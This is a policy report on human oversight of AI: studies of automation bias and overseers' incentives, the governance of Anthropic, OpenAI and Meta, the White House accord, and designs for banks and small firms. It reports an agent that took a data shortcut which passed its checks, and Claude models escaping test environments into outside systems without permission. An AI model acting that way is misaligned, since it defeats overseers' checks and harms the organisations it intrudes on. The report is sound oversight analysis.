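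Professionals seem to do less well when an AI system's fault is unfairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

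These overseers did have a small stake. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and they earned nothing for being fair. Every group was paid this way, so the experiment can't show whether the pay mattered. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This finding, which the EDPS also cites, comes from only 13 volunteers.

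### More work than anyone can read

An AI system can make thousands of decisions while a risk manager reads one loan file. Suppose a hiring tool screens 5,000 applications a day and wrongly rejects 50 good candidates. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each application can check 240 in eight hours. If she picks them at random, she will see two or three of the 50 on average. If she recognises errors about 40% of the time, as the participants did with hidden faults, she will catch about one wrongful rejection a day.

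Trying to check everything isn't much better. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

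Banks do something similar when they send only the riskier applications to a risk manager, as the bank in Berg's mortgage study did. An AI company can copy this only if it can reliably identify the risky cases. The EDPS says it is wrong to assume that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a rule for stopping.

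How well a company sorts cases can greatly affect the overseer's workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

Agents are even harder to check, because a correct answer can come from a faulty procedure. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly was close to the average, so the answer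 fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first counted it as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

These scientists had the right expertise, were looking for faults, and had set the task themselves. An ordinary overseer would probably have less time. Passi and Singh also cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Nobody can read records of that length for every decision.

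An overseer can save time by checking a few well-chosen signs. In another task, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could look normal even if the agent had misaligned two data files by one video frame, which would attach every label to the wrong moment. Examples from one laboratory can't show how common such errors are, but they do show why checking the final answer is not enough.

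### Paying people to check

If overseers with no stake still miss errors, an employer might pay them to look harder. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to explain why a person might not bother to check. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and working out the answer herself costs her λ in effort. The machine is right with probability P(AI), and she would be right with probability P(H). She does best for herself by accepting the machine's answer when

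P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose she gains 10 from a right answer, loses 10 from a wrong one, and loses 2 from the effort of working out her own answer. The last term is then 2/20, or 10 percentage points. If she would be right 85% of the time, she accepts the answer of any machine that is right at least 75% of the time, even if her own answer is more likely to be right.

The formula also shows a possible drawback of making an overseer independent. If she has a fixed salary and a safe job, any single decision matters less to her. If she gains only 2.5 from a right answer and loses 2.5 from a wrong one, the last term rises to 40 percentage points, and she accepts a machine that is right just 45% of the time. Removing her stake could remove both her bias and her reason to pay attention. An owner has more at stake, but part of that stake rewards her for finding nothing wrong.

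Holstein and colleagues tested their idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with advice from an AI system. The researchers paid three groups differently.

| Pay for each image | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6p for a correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p for a correct answer, plus 3p if the participant chose to solve it | 13.0% | 63.2% |
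| 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p if the participant chose to solve it and the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Some people collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. The bonus for uncertain cases helped more on images where people tended to be better than the AI, raising accuracy on them from 50% to 57%.

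Other tests found less effect from pay. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for correct ratings did not make raters more accurate, and did not appear to make them rely less on AI help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, but people let more errors through when flagging one meant the extra work of supplying the right figure.

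Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it, and that attitude to AI predicted performance better than anything else they measured. A firm might therefore get better oversight from a sceptic, and founders of AI companies are seldom sceptical of AI.

None of these experiments gave the overseer a share of the profit from keeping a system in use. They rewarded accuracy or effort, which gives people a reason to check the system, while a share of the profit gives them a reason to leave it alone. The participants studied by Köbis and colleagues could profit, but they were not overseers. Anyone estimating how a share of the profit would affect an AI overseer therefore still has to extrapolate from loan officers and auditors.

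These experiments also did not vary whether overseers had to answer for their mistakes, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of automation bias appears to depend partly on accountability.

### Targets and orders

Overseers in public agencies can face strong pressure even when nobody makes a profit. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system called Robodebt to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Staff were responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but the agency's internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

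Poland's job centres had a similar problem with an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A launch deadline at an AI company could create similar pressure, even if the overseer owned no shares.

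EU law addresses only part of this problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on developers, although deployers control many of its causes. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give the deployer's overseers more time or a manager who accepts overrides.

### Losing the skill to check

Overseers may also get worse at their work as AI systems get better. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people keep their skills through practice, and that AI is taking over the tasks they would practise on. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice what is missing from a contract. The article recommends that professionals regularly work without the system, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

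The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't measure any loss of skill. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that generating all their code with AI had made their own skills rusty. The experiment offers some indirect support. Advanced programmers dealt with 57% of the hidden faults and beginners with 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using an agent every day may not replace the skill of doing the work.

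Loss of skill would affect both independent officers and founders. If AI does most of the work, fewer people will gain the long experience of the business that made Saxon Bank's risk managers useful. A founder will also have a weaker claim to know the business best if she no longer does the work herself or follows it closely.

### Which lessons carry over

Incentives almost certainly affect oversight of AI as they do oversight of banks, because the effect isn't specific to banking. Auditors of polluting factories, loan officers and welfare staff all worked under rewards that favoured the wrong result, and their work suffered. A person who oversees an AI system and would lose money or standing by stopping it has the same problem.

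Like those who oversee banks, overseers of AI need the power to stop what they oversee, and they need it more urgently because AI agents act so quickly. A risk committee may have weeks to decide whether a bank should cut its mortgage lending, but an agent can delete files or send payments before a committee could meet. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that an error can also spread through an agent's later steps if nobody notices it.

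An AI overseer probably needs to know more than the bank cases suggest. At Barings and JPMorgan, the people checking could see signs of danger but lacked the power to act. An AI overseer may be able to stop the system but not know that she should.

The size of any effect is much less certain. Suppose an overseer recognises 40% of serious faults, but her share of the profit leads her to ignore a quarter of those. She then stops 30% of all serious faults. An equally skilled but independent overseer would stop 40%, and the other 60% would still get through. If the independent overseer knew the system less well and recognised only 25%, replacing her would make oversight worse. Nobody has measured these figures for AI overseers in real companies, and they would probably differ between systems.

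It is also uncertain how much a board can add if it can't judge the evidence. In the study by Stulz and colleagues, expertise on a bank's risk committee was associated with fewer bad loans, but only where the bank had set up the committee voluntarily. A director with a finance background can question a forecast of loan losses, but few directors could have spotted the problem with the fruit flies, because a summary for the board would have shown an accurate result.

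Directors don't need technical knowledge to protect an overseer's job and pay, or to ask how often managers have overruled her. But they would need a second expert to check whether her judgement is sound, and directors who can't assess the evidence may also struggle to tell whether that expert is good or just reassuring.

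## Oversight designs at large AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have published rules on who may approve or hold back a model. These rules can be judged by the five features of an oversight post: the overseer's stake in the profit, who appoints them, whom they report to, their power to stop the system, and their access to evidence.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

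Anthropic manages its most serious risks under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it first adopted in 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy covers catastrophes such as a biological attack made with a model's help, or sabotage by a model working inside the company. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on the models it has released and on any internal model that poses much greater risks than earlier ones.

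Staff specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees.

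The board and the trust must approve a report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. This requirement is reasonable, because commercial pressure makes "our competitors are doing it anyway" a very attractive argument. But "our safeguards are good enough" is at least as attractive to someone with a stake in the product, and the chief executive and the officer can accept that argument without approval from the board or the trust.

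The officer has considerable formal power. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and interprets the policy when its wording is unclear. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. But the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or for who appoints, pays and dismisses the officer.

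Staff can report that Anthropic has broken the policy either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Having only the first option would be a serious weakness. A complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one member of the board. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, including unfounded ones.

Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Jared Kaplan*. The July 2026 policy doesn't name the officer. Few people have Kaplan's scientific knowledge, since he helped write some of the research that led companies to build ever larger models. He also has a very large financial stake. Forbes estimates from January, published in Fortune (2026), put the wealth of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at $3.7 billion. In August, *Anthropic's potential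 $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put the wealth of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at $15.5 billion, so Kaplan's has probably grown too.

If nearly all of this wealth is in Anthropic shares, a decision that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost Kaplan about $37 million, based on the January estimate, and Amodei about $155 million, based on the August one. The co-founders plan to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune. This weakens the selfish motive but doesn't remove the conflict, because a founder who plans to give the money to charity also wants the shares to be worth more.

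Anthropic is much stricter about outsiders than insiders. The organisation that reviews a risk report, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have a close family or romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Insiders with the same ties may help to write or approve the report. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was working on the policy in February 2025 and reporting to Kaplan.

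Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, which is an improvement on letting the company choose them alone. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment in public, so their comments arrive after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision.

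### How much power the trust has

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent part of Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of share that pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. A majority of the board could presumably replace a chief executive who took reckless risks, and few overseers at other companies have such a strong sanction.

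The founders also keep a great deal of power. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Daniela Amodei chairs the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may have trouble telling whether a risk report is sound, and would depend on the outside reviewers they help choose.

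The trust has gained some influence this year. Since April it has been able to order outside reviews, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. It still can't stop a particular model under the ordinary procedure. Its main power is to change the board, which is far too drastic a response to a dispute about whether a model needs another month of testing.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI took its chief executive, Sam Altman, off its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. The committee, which previously could only make recommendations, gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

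The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and said the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of the business, which should help him hear about problems early. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, which is outside the 48-month period that the journal PNAS uses for competing interests.

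| Feature | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in profit | Kaplan, named in 2024, is a co-founder with shares worth billions | The members' parent charity owns a large share of the business |
| Appointment and dismissal | The policy has no rule | It is a committee of the charity's board |
| Reporting line | Decides with the chief executive, then informs the board and the trust | The charity's board |
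| Power to stop | Approves development and release jointly with the chief executive | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
| Evidence | Full reports and internal criticism | Briefings from the company's leaders |

OpenAI's committee is more independent than Anthropic's officer. It still has some profit motive, since the foundation will have more money to give away if OpenAI does well. Bret Taylor also chairs the boards of both the foundation and the business. But serving on the committee does not by itself force any member to choose between a safe decision and a personal fortune on the scale of Kaplan's.

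The committee is weaker in its authority and its access to evidence. Fortune's 2025 profile of Kolter describes a panel of four people who can halt a release. But in an earlier statement, OpenAI said that the committee would have the authority to delay a release "along with the full board", and that the company's leadership would brief it on safety evaluations. Four people with other jobs, who rely on briefings from the executives they supervise, can easily miss a problem that those executives have missed or played down. They need their own staff with access to the test logs.

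Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality, according to Tech-Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*. If it never has, OpenAI may be bringing it only safe models because it expects hard questions, or the committee may be approving whatever it receives. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many releases the committee delayed each year and how many it allowed only with conditions, without naming the models.

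Control over releases also comes too late for some dangers, because they arise during testing. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. A committee that could only delay a launch would not have prevented any of these incidents. Anthropic's officer is better placed to prevent them because the officer also approves decisions about development, although having this post did not prevent the four cases at Anthropic.

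### Meta and the founder who controls the votes

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, chairs its board and controls a majority of its shareholder votes. A director can be independent in the usual sense, with no job at the company and no large contract with it, and still depend on his votes to keep her seat. If she sat on a safety committee and voted to hold back a model he wanted to release, he could decline to re-elect her.

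Meta is a harder case than Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's founders can't easily remove directors whom the trust has chosen, and OpenAI's committee is part of a charity that controls the business. At Meta, the same person holds the largest stake, ultimately decides who supervises him, and can stop or release a model. The studies of banks have mixed results on whether having one person as both chief executive and chair increases risk, but shareholders at most of those banks could vote the chief executive out. A safety committee at Meta would need external protection, such as a law or a binding agreement with a regulator that prevents its members from being removed during a dispute.

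### The White House accord and the EU code

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each developer should set up. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has close counterparts to these layers, and both designs resemble the three lines of defence that banks use.

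| Task | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the risk | Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Executives such as the heads of research and product manage the risks their work creates |
| Checking from inside | An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | At least one other executive, who may not run research or product development, monitors the risks |
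| Auditing | An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Internal audit checks the whole arrangement |
| Supervising | An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors | A board committee or another independent body supervises |

The accord makes an outside auditor one of its standard layers, which goes further than the code and further than Anthropic's own policy, under which many risk reports need no outside review. But the code has the better rule for people inside the company. It forbids a head of research from also leading the internal team that checks research, which the accord apparently allows. A chief science officer who is also the company's main risk officer would probably fail the code's test, unless the company gave the monitoring role to somebody else.

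None of the four layers in Mascellino's account includes an explicit power to stop a model. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but a company could promise to fix a fault in the next version and release the current one anyway. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), in the trade magazine *Human Resources Director*, reports that the accord names no auditors. The EU code is voluntary too, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

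The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

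A company can hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor will apply, and it writes those standards itself. If the auditor pushes for strict standards in January, the company may be less willing to renew her contract. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without an outside report on any of its models.

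The board committee's meeting will be a better sign of whether the accord changes anything. At OpenAI, an existing committee could take on the task. Anthropic would need to form one because its trust is not a board committee, and the directors the trust elected would be the obvious members. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would be a problem for any committee.

### How the arrangements have worked

The most detailed outside judgement of any of these systems comes from METR. In October 2026 it published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report that claimed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

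METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

So the two people with the final say had approved a report that reached a plausible conclusion on poor evidence. A founder's wish to go ahead could have made a thin argument look sufficient. A team with no stake might also have written a weak report, because the methods for detecting misalignment are immature. One review can't show which explanation is right. If later reviews found that Anthropic's errors nearly always favoured release, the first explanation would become much more likely.

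The review also counts in favour of Anthropic's arrangement. The company gave a critic access to embarrassing material, and the critic published an unflattering verdict even though it depends on developers for access. Anthropic doesn't claim that its present system is good enough. It calls outside review an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. In its policy, it says the best solution would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. This would take the final decision away from Amodei and the officer.

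Other critics object that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The first version of its policy included that commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

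A thousand signatures show that many people distrust Anthropic, but they are weak evidence about whether its oversight works. The accusation about racing has better support. By Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

Anthropic's policy responds to the complaint about pausing by arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument is reasonable and could well be true. But a person with billions of dollars in the company would want to believe it, so someone without shares should judge whether it applies in each case. The board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on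 comparisons with competitors, which at least partly meets this need.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors but can't yet show that catastrophic risk is under control. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. The company decides for itself whether it is in either situation.

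Anthropic has also restrained itself when no rule required it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks. He also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

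This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of AI progress. It also measures how much the delay changes the date at which somebody builds a dangerous system, while the delay's stated purpose was to make one company's next model safer. Six weeks could make a real difference to that model's safety even if it hardly changes the date. But the delay doesn't show that anyone could have made Amodei hold back. If he doesn't want a delay next time, the officer is the only other person with a say before the decision.

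### A design for a large bank or hospital

A large bank or hospital that uses AI has an advantage over the companies that build it. Most of its income doesn't depend on any single AI tool, so it can switch one off without risking its survival. The conflict of interest usually lies with the executive who chose the tool, promised savings and has already cut her budget to match. The firm can also give the conflicting jobs to different people.

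The design below uses the parts of the evidence that are strongest. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can't make it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a tool and answer for its results | The head of the department that will use it | The developer's sales staff |
| Approve a high-risk use or a major change | The department head and an AI risk officer, who must both sign | The department head |
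| Halt the tool | Any trained user for her own cases, and the risk officer for the whole firm | Nobody needs permission first |
| Restart it | The risk officer, or an appeal panel | The department head or the chief executive |
| Appoint, pay and dismiss the risk officer | The board's risk committee | The chief executive |
| Hear an appeal | Two outside directors and a specialist from another institution | Anyone whose pay or budget depends on the tool |

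Requiring both signatures lets the officer block the tool, the kind of power that reduced defaults in Berg's study of mortgages. The department head remains responsible for any harm, so she can't stop checking for problems just because the officer has signed. Before she signs, she should write down the strongest case against using the tool. This takes an afternoon, and it narrowed the gap between the two sides in the lawsuit experiments.

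Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check 200 head scans a day for bleeding, and the tool saves radiologists three minutes per scan. After the developer updates it, a radiologist finds two bleeds it missed. She stops using it for her own patients and tells the risk officer, who halts its use throughout the hospital. The department head appeals, and the panel has three days to decide.

A three-day halt takes up 30 hours of radiologists' time. Suppose a faulty update causes staff to miss one more bleed in every 1,000 scans, or 0.6 over the three days. Even if the officer thinks a fault is only 20% likely, the halt prevents 0.12 missed bleeds on average, which is roughly a one-in-eight chance of saving a patient from a serious error. Most hospitals would gladly accept 30 hours of extra work for that. The answer could change if the extra work made urgent patients wait, so the officer can use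 the power to halt the tool in practice only if the hospital keeps enough staff, with enough practice at reading scans unaided, to manage without it.

The tool should stay off until the panel decides, which gives the department head a strong reason to bring her evidence quickly. If the halt expired automatically after three days, she could get the tool turned back on by being too busy to attend the hearing. The panel should give its reasons to the board in writing. If the officer still thinks the tool is dangerous, she should be free to tell the regulator.

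Removing the officer's bonus is not enough, because an officer with no stake may halt the tool too readily or check it too lightly. The risk committee could pay her a good fixed salary plus a modest sum for accuracy. To measure accuracy, internal auditors would plant known errors and correct but suspicious-looking results in copies of the tool's past output, then record how well her team told them apart. The hospital would have to vary the planted errors, or her team would learn to look only for those. The Gujarat reforms included both surprise checks and pay for accuracy.

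The overseer also needs evidence that the department using the AI tool doesn't control. Complaints from patients or borrowers should go to both her office and the department, and the contract with the developer should give her the tool's logs and advance notice of every update. A hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans the tool passed as clear. A bank has a harder problem, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of the applicants its system narrowly rejected. If they repay as often as the borrowers it accepted, the system is turning away good customers.

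A large bank can put the AI risk officer in the chief risk officer's department, as long as neither of them earns more when lending grows. A hospital may have no such department, and its medical director often has targets for waiting times and costs that an AI tool may be her best hope of meeting. The officer would do better to report directly to the risk committee than to the medical director. The committee should have at least one member who can question technical evidence. It should also set the officer's pay and budget, because a chief executive who can't dismiss the officer can still leave her with too few staff to monitor the hospital's AI tools.

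The committee should publish how often the officer halted a tool and how often the panel reversed her. If the panel reverses her nearly every time, she may be too nervous or the panel may be too close to management. An outside reviewer could read the panel's written reasons to find out which.

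## Oversight in small firms and one-person businesses

A recruitment firm with five employees can't appoint a risk officer, an appeal panel and a board committee to oversee one piece of software. The owner chose the AI tool, keeps the money it saves, and may be the only person with the authority to switch it off. In a one-person business, the owner is also the only person inside the business who could notice a fault. Firms this small need compensating controls, which are safeguards used when there are too few people to separate the roles.

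Financial regulators have long had to decide what to require of very small firms, because a broker or an investment adviser can be a single person who handles other people's savings.

### How financial regulators treat small firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Its *3110. Supervision* bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to anyone they supervise, or depending on that person for their pay or job. A firm can depart from these rules if its size or the supervisor's position makes compliance impossible, but it must record why and explain how its arrangement still provides proper supervision.

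FINRA expects such exceptions mainly in single-person firms and for a firm's most senior executives. Both a sole trader and the chief executive of a large broker can therefore qualify, since neither has a superior to supervise them.

Some duties apply to every firm. Firms must have procedures to stop conflicts of interest from undermining supervision, including the conflict that arises when the person being supervised brings in a lot of revenue. They must also review their business every year and respond to written complaints. In a separate notice, FINRA reminds firms to conduct focused reviews of one-person supervisory offices.

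In a one-person firm, the owner writes the explanation of why she supervises herself, and perhaps nobody else reads it until an examiner visits. It becomes useful then, because the examiner can check whether she did what she promised.

British rules also adjust to the size of the firm. Under the FCA's *SYSC 6.1 Compliance*, compliance staff at banks and many investment firms may not take part in the activities they monitor, and their pay must not compromise their objectivity. A firm can set both rules aside if it shows that they are disproportionate to its business and that its compliance work is still effective. It must then keep reassessing whether the arrangement does any damage, and its compliance staff must still have enough authority, expertise and information.

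Whether a firm qualifies for the exemption depends on more than its size. Under the FCA's guidance, an online platform that arranges loans between members of the public is unlikely to qualify if it offers lenders a ready-made portfolio with a target rate of return. The FCA gives no reason there, but a platform that advertises a rate has an obvious motive to be optimistic about the loans in the portfolio.

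The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, has the least strict rules of the three on who does the checking. The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers* (2003) introduced Rule 206(4)-7 after scandals in which fund managers had put their own interests ahead of investors'. The rule requires every registered adviser to adopt written compliance policies, review them yearly, and name a chief compliance officer with the knowledge and authority to enforce them.

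Some commenters wanted the SEC to exempt small advisers. It refused, saying that the rule was flexible enough for them and that small firms can have conflicts of interest too. But it confirmed that an adviser need not hire anyone new for the post, so an owner can appoint herself.

In the same document, the SEC set much stricter terms for investment funds. A fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the compliance officer's appointment and pay, and it can prevent the company that manages the fund from removing her. A small adviser may have nobody except its owner to make these decisions.

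None of these rules requires a small firm to hire an outside checker. Regulators rely on written explanations and the chance that an examiner will read them. A recruitment firm that uses AI may never face an examination, so this approach would be much weaker there.

### When the owner is the compliance officer

*In the Matter of One Thousand & One Voices Management, LLC*, which the SEC settled in January 2025, shows how badly self-supervision can go. The case concerns a Colorado firm that managed a private investment fund. The firm's founder was also its sole owner, chief executive and chief compliance officer. He and his companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

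According to the SEC, the firm and a sister company charged two funds between 2019 and 2023 for expenses that the companies or the founder should have paid. The funds paid about $1.3 million for outside financial services, which the firm had previously paid a salaried finance chief to provide, and about $214,000 for public relations. One fund received invoices totaling more than $2.4 million that included vague items such as "Various Expenses".

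The founder put most of his living and business costs on company credit cards, and the firm charged some of his family's travel to a fund. His assistant and an outside finance firm tried to match the charges with his work calendar, often months later. When they couldn't tell what a charge was for, they asked him, and he approved the result.

The firm had no written policy for dividing expenses between itself and the funds, and the founder was the officer responsible for adopting one. The SEC ordered repayment of almost $1.8 million, including interest. It treated the amount as paid because the firm had written off money that one of the funds owed it.

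The charges didn't require proof of intent, and much of the order describes a failure to take reasonable care. The founder may have known that the funds shouldn't pay, or he may have found it easy to believe that they should. A separate compliance officer could have dealt with either problem by asking for receipts.

Combining business and compliance roles failed in a different way at Momentum Advisors, where the managing partner had also been the compliance officer. According to the SEC (2025), he directly supervised the chief operating officer, who misappropriated about $223,000 between August 2021 and February 2024 from companies owned by a fund. The law firm Willkie's *Recent SEC Enforcement Cases Against Chief Compliance Officers* (2025) adds that he knew of warning signs, such as a large rise in one company's expenses, but didn't investigate. He held two of the roles that carried a responsibility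 to question the spending. This case also ended in a settlement, which covered separate breaches of his own.

Willkie describes two more cases from 2025. When SEC examiners asked one compliance officer for evidence of annual reviews, the officer created and backdated documents for three years. Another compliance officer altered about 170 forms on which staff had asked permission to trade, and signed some on a portfolio manager's behalf without the manager's knowledge. Willkie doesn't mention whether either officer held another post.

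Four cases can't show how often oversight fails when the owner is also the compliance officer, because the SEC brings cases against firms where something went wrong, and there is no public list of owners who supervised themselves well. Advisers must name their compliance officer when they register, so a better study could compare the number of problems examiners found at firms where the owner holds the post and at firms of similar size with a separate officer.

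### What the EU AI Act asks of a small firm

Like the founder of a larger company, a sole trader can appoint herself as overseer under the AI Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A sole trader therefore counts as a deployer, but she would need outside help to confirm a biometric match because that requires two people.

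The 2026 amendments make compliance cheaper for small firms but don't excuse them from oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simpler technical documents, lighter expectations for quality management, priority access to supervised test schemes, and lower limits on fines. The first two mainly help developers. Small firms already had all four concessions, and companies with up to 749 employees can now qualify if their turnover or balance sheet is small enough.

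Lawmakers also relaxed the general duty to train staff, so firms must now take measures to support AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The European Union says the stricter duty burdened smaller firms in particular. The change makes little difference to a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, because Article 26 still requires a trained overseer.

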